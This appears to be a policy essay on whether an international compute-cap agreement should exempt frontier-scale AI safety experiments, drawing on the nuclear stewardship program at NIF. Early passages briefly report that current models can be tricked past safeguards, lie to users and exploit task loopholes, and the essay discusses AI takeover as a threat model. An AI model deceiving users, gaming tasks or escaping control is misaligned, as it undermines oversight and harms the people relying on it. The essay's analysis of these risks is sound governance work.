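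Much safety research doesn't need frontier-scale computing, because researchers can study models that already exist. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, describe some of the problems in today's models (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Users can still trick leading models into giving answers the developers tried to block, and the models also lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks. Anyone can download some fairly powerful models and investigate such behaviour. In the conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues estimate that training two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about $4\times10^{24}$ and $5\times10^{24}$ FLOP respectively.

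Researchers can use small models to find out how a change in training affects the result. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and public data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025, and trained each combination with at most $10^{19}$ FLOP. They found that better data had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. They were studying capability, but a safety researcher could vary a training method in the same way, with a ten-millionth of the compute of a $10^{26}$ FLOP run. Their tests were mostly fairly easy multiple-choice questions, though. Models that small are unlikely to keep up a deception through hours of work, so they can't show whether a training method would prevent it.

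How well a method works can also depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses training improvements that help little or even do harm in small runs but help more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a design is 1.1 times as efficient as the alternative at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. This work is also about capability, and there is less direct evidence on safety methods. But if the value of a training improvement can depend so much on scale, a safety method that works on small models might fail on large ones.

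Researchers can answer some large-scale questions without training a model from scratch. Developers usually pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at prediction after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A researcher studying how reinforcement learning encourages dishonesty could start from an existing pretrained model, although the experiment might also make that model more capable.

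Some researchers would use large computers to run models rather than train them. They hope AI systems could do years of research on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, in much less time. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it "an irresponsible gamble".

They also argue that no experiment can fully settle the hardest question, which is whether a safety method will still work once an AI system is capable enough to take over. If the system does take over, nobody gets a second try. A test at frontier scale shows whether the method still works in a somewhat larger model, but researchers must guess whether it will keep working beyond that point.

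Safety research therefore needs frontier-scale training most when someone plans to build a more capable model and wants to know whether the safety methods will still work on it, and much less if everyone stops at the present models. Similarly, the case for NIF became stronger when designers began to change the warheads instead of only maintaining them.

### What the proposals would allow

The MIRI draft is one of the strictest proposals. It would begin with the United States and China and prohibit any new training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would reach the lower threshold in

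$$\frac{10^{22}}{16\times4\times10^{14}}\approx1.6\times10^{6}\ \text{s},$$

or 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the upper one.

The draft would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to track clusters of about five chips after one year and two chips after two years to get the same assurance. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the limits would not cover it.

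Scher and colleagues want these research limits to be narrow, with exceptions for safe, specialized uses such as self-driving cars. They expect governments to enforce the limits through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. A new safety method would be unfamiliar too, so its inventors would need approval before testing it on a medium-sized model.

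One condition suggested in the proposal for ending the halt is that the alignment field has a track record of solving problems successfully for years. Under the draft's limits, researchers would have to build that record mostly on existing models and small new ones. Another possible condition is a globally monitored AI development project, which is the closest the proposal comes to a shared laboratory.

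Other proposals rely on openness. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that anyone could see what any AI researcher sees and run any experiment that any researcher can run. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, with no global regulator. According to the plan, this is feasible because about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare.

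Such a plan has less need for a special exemption for safety research, because governments would see each experiment and could agree to ban the ones they disliked. But the same openness would spread methods for building more capable models, and the plan is meant to let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

A third group of proposals would limit how a company divides its computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustration in which research on capabilities falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute, while other research, including safety work, rises from 4 to 11 percent. In a companion post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by about a year.

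Under this plan, work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that such a rule will penalize some harmless research, because the opposite mistake is worse. They note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but they prefer to exempt narrow safety research unless experts cannot agree on what qualifies.

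An economic model supports their caution. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that when a company moves computing power from its customers to safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions. In the model, committing to a fixed share for safety before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

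### A run ten times over the cap

Suppose an agreement like the MIRI draft is in force and a laboratory asks to train a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP. It has a method that makes small models more honest and wants to know whether the method still works in a large one. With 10,000 H100 chips, the run would take

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^4\times4\times10^{14}}=2.5\times10^6\ \text{s},$$

or about 29 days. If the method changes pretraining, a careful test also needs a second model trained without it, because otherwise nobody could be sure that the method caused any improvement. The laboratory would then be asking to train two models over the cap, one of them deliberately without the safety method.

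An inspector could see a good deal of this. Dean and Larsen want companies to log who owns each research job, which chips it uses and when, its code and data, and any AI agent that started it. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Together, these measures might provide the following evidence:

| What the inspector examines | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
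|---|---|---|
| Chips, power use and running time | Whether the run stayed within $10^{25}$ FLOP | How capable the model is |
| Code and training data | Whether the run includes the safety method | Whether other changes are there to make training more efficient |
| Accuracy at predicting text | Roughly how strong the model is after pretraining | What reinforcement learning could add later |
| Logs of later use | Who used the model and whether its output went into other training | What happens to copies on unmonitored computers |
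| Interviews with staff | The stated purpose and plan | How staff will later use what they learned |

Afterwards the laboratory would know more about its safety method. It would also have two models above the legal cap, copies saved during training and a tested recipe for training at that scale. Its staff would have learned how performance changes between the cap and ten times the cap, which would help them plan a larger run.

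The models are the hardest part to control. A model with 500 billion weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could watch the laboratory delete its copies but could not prove that none remained.

It would be harder to hide the run itself under a false label. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish descriptions of about 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If the safety test accounted for a tenth of that compute, the chance that the sample included it would be about

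$$1-(1-0.1)^{30}\approx0.96.$$

The auditor would then have to decide whether the label was fair. Dean and Larsen list misclassified capabilities work among the abuses that worry them most, and note that it can happen without deliberate deception. Under their rule, this run would count as capabilities work because it trains a more capable model.

A limit on shares of compute also can't enforce a low cap on single runs. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could hold errors to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100 chips, 6 percent is 60,000 chips, enough to finish the $10^{25}$ run in five days. Their method could still slow a company down a lot, but enforcing the MIRI cap would require inspectors to account for nearly every large cluster.

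A permit could restrict what happens after the run. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses rules that would stop companies from using their newest models for AI research until some months had passed. Under such a rule, the laboratory could test the new models for honesty but not use them to design the next ones. Inspectors could check compliance only on computers they monitored.

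### Where the comparison with NIF fails

Measurements from the AI laboratory's run would be dual-use, like those from an ignition shot at NIF, because the same data can help both a safety researcher and the designer of the next model.

However, a NIF shot is far smaller than a weapon and leaves only data and a destroyed target, whereas a frontier training run produces a working example of what the agreement limits, and its owner can easily copy it. A closer nuclear parallel would be permission to build a complete warhead to study its safety.

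Copying also weakens the penalties for cheating. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers an agreement in which countries could destroy a cheater's data centres. The cheater might get its models and research insights out just before the attack and have a head start when everyone rebuilt.

Another difference is that weapons scientists can check their work against records of past nuclear tests, while AI safety researchers have no such records for systems more capable than today's. This gives AI safety researchers a stronger scientific case for large new experiments, even though those experiments are more dangerous.

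The AI limit would also lose force as training methods improved. NIF's yields have risen with better capsules, but its experiments still need an enormous laser. In AI, better algorithms and data let a smaller run do the work of a larger one, and Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Estimates of its speed vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the figure for 2023 to 2025 at 16 to 60, including improvements made after pretraining. If the compute needed falls by a factor $g$ each year, a tenfold fall takes $\ln 10/\ln g$ years:

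| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Older estimate cited by Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 25 months |
| Epoch AI | 6 times | 15 months |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team | 16–60 times | 7–10 months |

If progress continued at these rates, within about two years, and perhaps within seven months, everyone could match the exempted model without exceeding the cap. The exemption would give its holder only a temporary lead. If the agreement stopped algorithmic research, the lead could last much longer, so a strict agreement makes an exemption more valuable to its holder.

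The safety run could also speed up algorithmic progress. If it revealed an improvement as large as the transformer's, and the laboratory published it, every other laboratory could do with $10^{24}$ FLOP what used to take $7.2\times10^{24}$, and so gain most of the advantage of the exemption without a permit.

Recent progress may have been faster than the older estimates imply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed sample of the company's code. Their prediction error, called loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The period since the change is short and the data come from one company, so this may not last.

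Kaplan's disclosure about compute started an argument about its implications for agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a user called it "really bad news" for frameworks that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covered only most of Anthropic's models, so the strongest might have used more. He added that the important question was how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. A cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP would not have affected most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The MIRI cap is a hundred times lower, so Kaplan's figure doesn't show that the MIRI cap would fail.

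Limiting loss instead of compute would account for better algorithms, but Kaplan sees drawbacks in this too. The measure does not cover reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic expects that such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the delay to find better training methods.

### When the laboratory is a company

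NIF belongs to the US government, but private companies own most of the leading AI models in the United States. A company with an exemption could sell access to the resulting model, or use it to improve other products, unless the permit forbade this.

Private ownership also affects what the public learns. Outside evaluators had extensive access to the company for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is reasonable if the purpose is to slow development, since publishing the details could speed it up. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell how much each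 consideration mattered.

Companies can still choose to reveal more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its compute. OpenAI published the data that Cotra and Denain used. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the release helps competitors but that shared safety measures are more urgent (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

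In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since called for legislation that would require companies to have outside evaluators on the inside and would set speed limits, but he opposes a complete pause. Anthropic would gain from some versions of these rules, though that doesn't make the rules wrong.

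On stewardship, Clinton relied on the advice of laboratories that also wanted new machines. A similar conflict of interest could arise if a government relied on AI companies to say which experiments safety required, because their advice would influence the size of their own exemption. The government would need advisers who understood the research and had no stake in the model.

### Why better monitoring may not help

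In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that better monitoring can make an AI agreement harder to reach. Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare all training runs above a certain size and let each other monitor them. To check a declaration, a monitor might want data on chips, network traffic and the training itself. The same data could reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power, which sites do military work and how a company organizes its research.

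Better analysis makes this problem worse. Software that can recognize a forbidden run from a few records can also infer other secrets from them, and a rival can keep the records and study them again years later with better software. A government that fears this will share less. Opponents of the agreement can then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more access, which makes that government more fearful.

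Daley proposes designing monitoring systems to report whether a run complies and as little else as possible, with a record the inspected country can check. He calls this property filterability. Researchers have reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he considers filterability unproven against a determined state.

A safety exemption would make filterability harder to achieve. Inspectors have to count operations to enforce a simple cap, and a chip might one day do that while revealing little else. To check that a run over the cap is really for safety, they have to understand the code, the data and the experiment's design, which companies most want to hide. This means judging the run's purpose, which outsiders could not do at NIF either.

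Daley gives a historical example that applies well to an exemption. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, and the United States asked for seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground explosions, which were the hardest to verify. The treaty stopped tests in the open air, but the exception let the United States keep developing weapons with underground tests for another three decades.

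Daley does not think nuclear history is a good guide to whether countries will want an AI agreement. Some nuclear treaties worked partly because each side accepted that it could not protect itself from the other's weapons. If the first country to build a sufficiently advanced AI gained a lasting advantage, the country in the lead would have much less reason to accept limits. Daley uses the nuclear cases to study how inspections work, and assumes that both governments want some restraint.

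The comparison is also weak on timing. If inspectors discover a forbidden run after someone has copied the model, Daley says, they have "information, not a warning". Scientists spent two decades designing the test ban's monitoring system, and he thinks an AI equivalent must move much faster. An exempted run would need monitoring while it was under way, with someone able to stop it at once.

### Exempt, license or refuse

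A broad exemption would be the easiest for safety researchers to use, but it would also do the most damage to the agreement, because companies already have reasons to train larger models and could add a safety question to nearly any run. The United States could give NIF wide freedom because no shot there makes a weapon, but exempted AI laboratories would produce the same models the agreement restricts, so giving them that freedom would largely defeat the cap.

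An agreement with no exemption for safety research would be much easier to verify, but it has drawbacks. *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* supports building the ability to slow down, but warns that restraint can make things worse, including for safety. This could happen if researchers never learned which methods fail in larger models, and developers then relied on untested methods in the first large model they trained after the agreement ended.

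This drawback is small at first if researchers can study the models that already exist. Training some of these took far more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, so they would remain more capable than most models anyone could legally train. But the strongest ones belong to companies, and outside researchers would need much better access than they usually get. For many questions, they would have to examine the models' internals and retrain parts of them, which they can't do through a chat window.

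A licensed, shared facility could later support larger experiments. An international body would train one model for many research groups, keep it on guarded computers and let only the results leave. Scientists could compete for time on the model, as they do for time at NIF and Laser Mégajoule. No company would own the model, and research groups would not each need their own.

A shared facility would still be dangerous. It would hold a model that many governments and companies wanted, and Scher and colleagues argue that an international body would know no better than anyone else how to align a much more capable one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists theft and internal power grabs among the threats to a centralized project. Among other measures, it recommends firm limits, approved by the project's board, on how much authority AI systems have over research. A shared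 facility would need similar rules, and governments would have to agree on where to put it and who could shut it down.

Licensing also depends on the licensing body being willing to refuse applications. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes plans that let companies continue if they can persuade auditors that a model is safe. Nobody knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a dangerously capable model, and the pressure to continue would be strong, so Westover expects approval to become a formality. Licensing a single experiment is a narrower decision than permitting a product's release, but the danger is similar if the licensing body's staff and budget depend on approving more runs.

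For a low cap like MIRI's, the best starting point is probably to allow no exemption for new training above it and to give researchers much wider access to existing models. A shared facility would be worth its risks only when governments were seriously considering a higher cap and needed to know which safety methods would still work at that scale. The facility could then start with a model only slightly larger than those researchers had already studied, and make each later increase depend on what they found.
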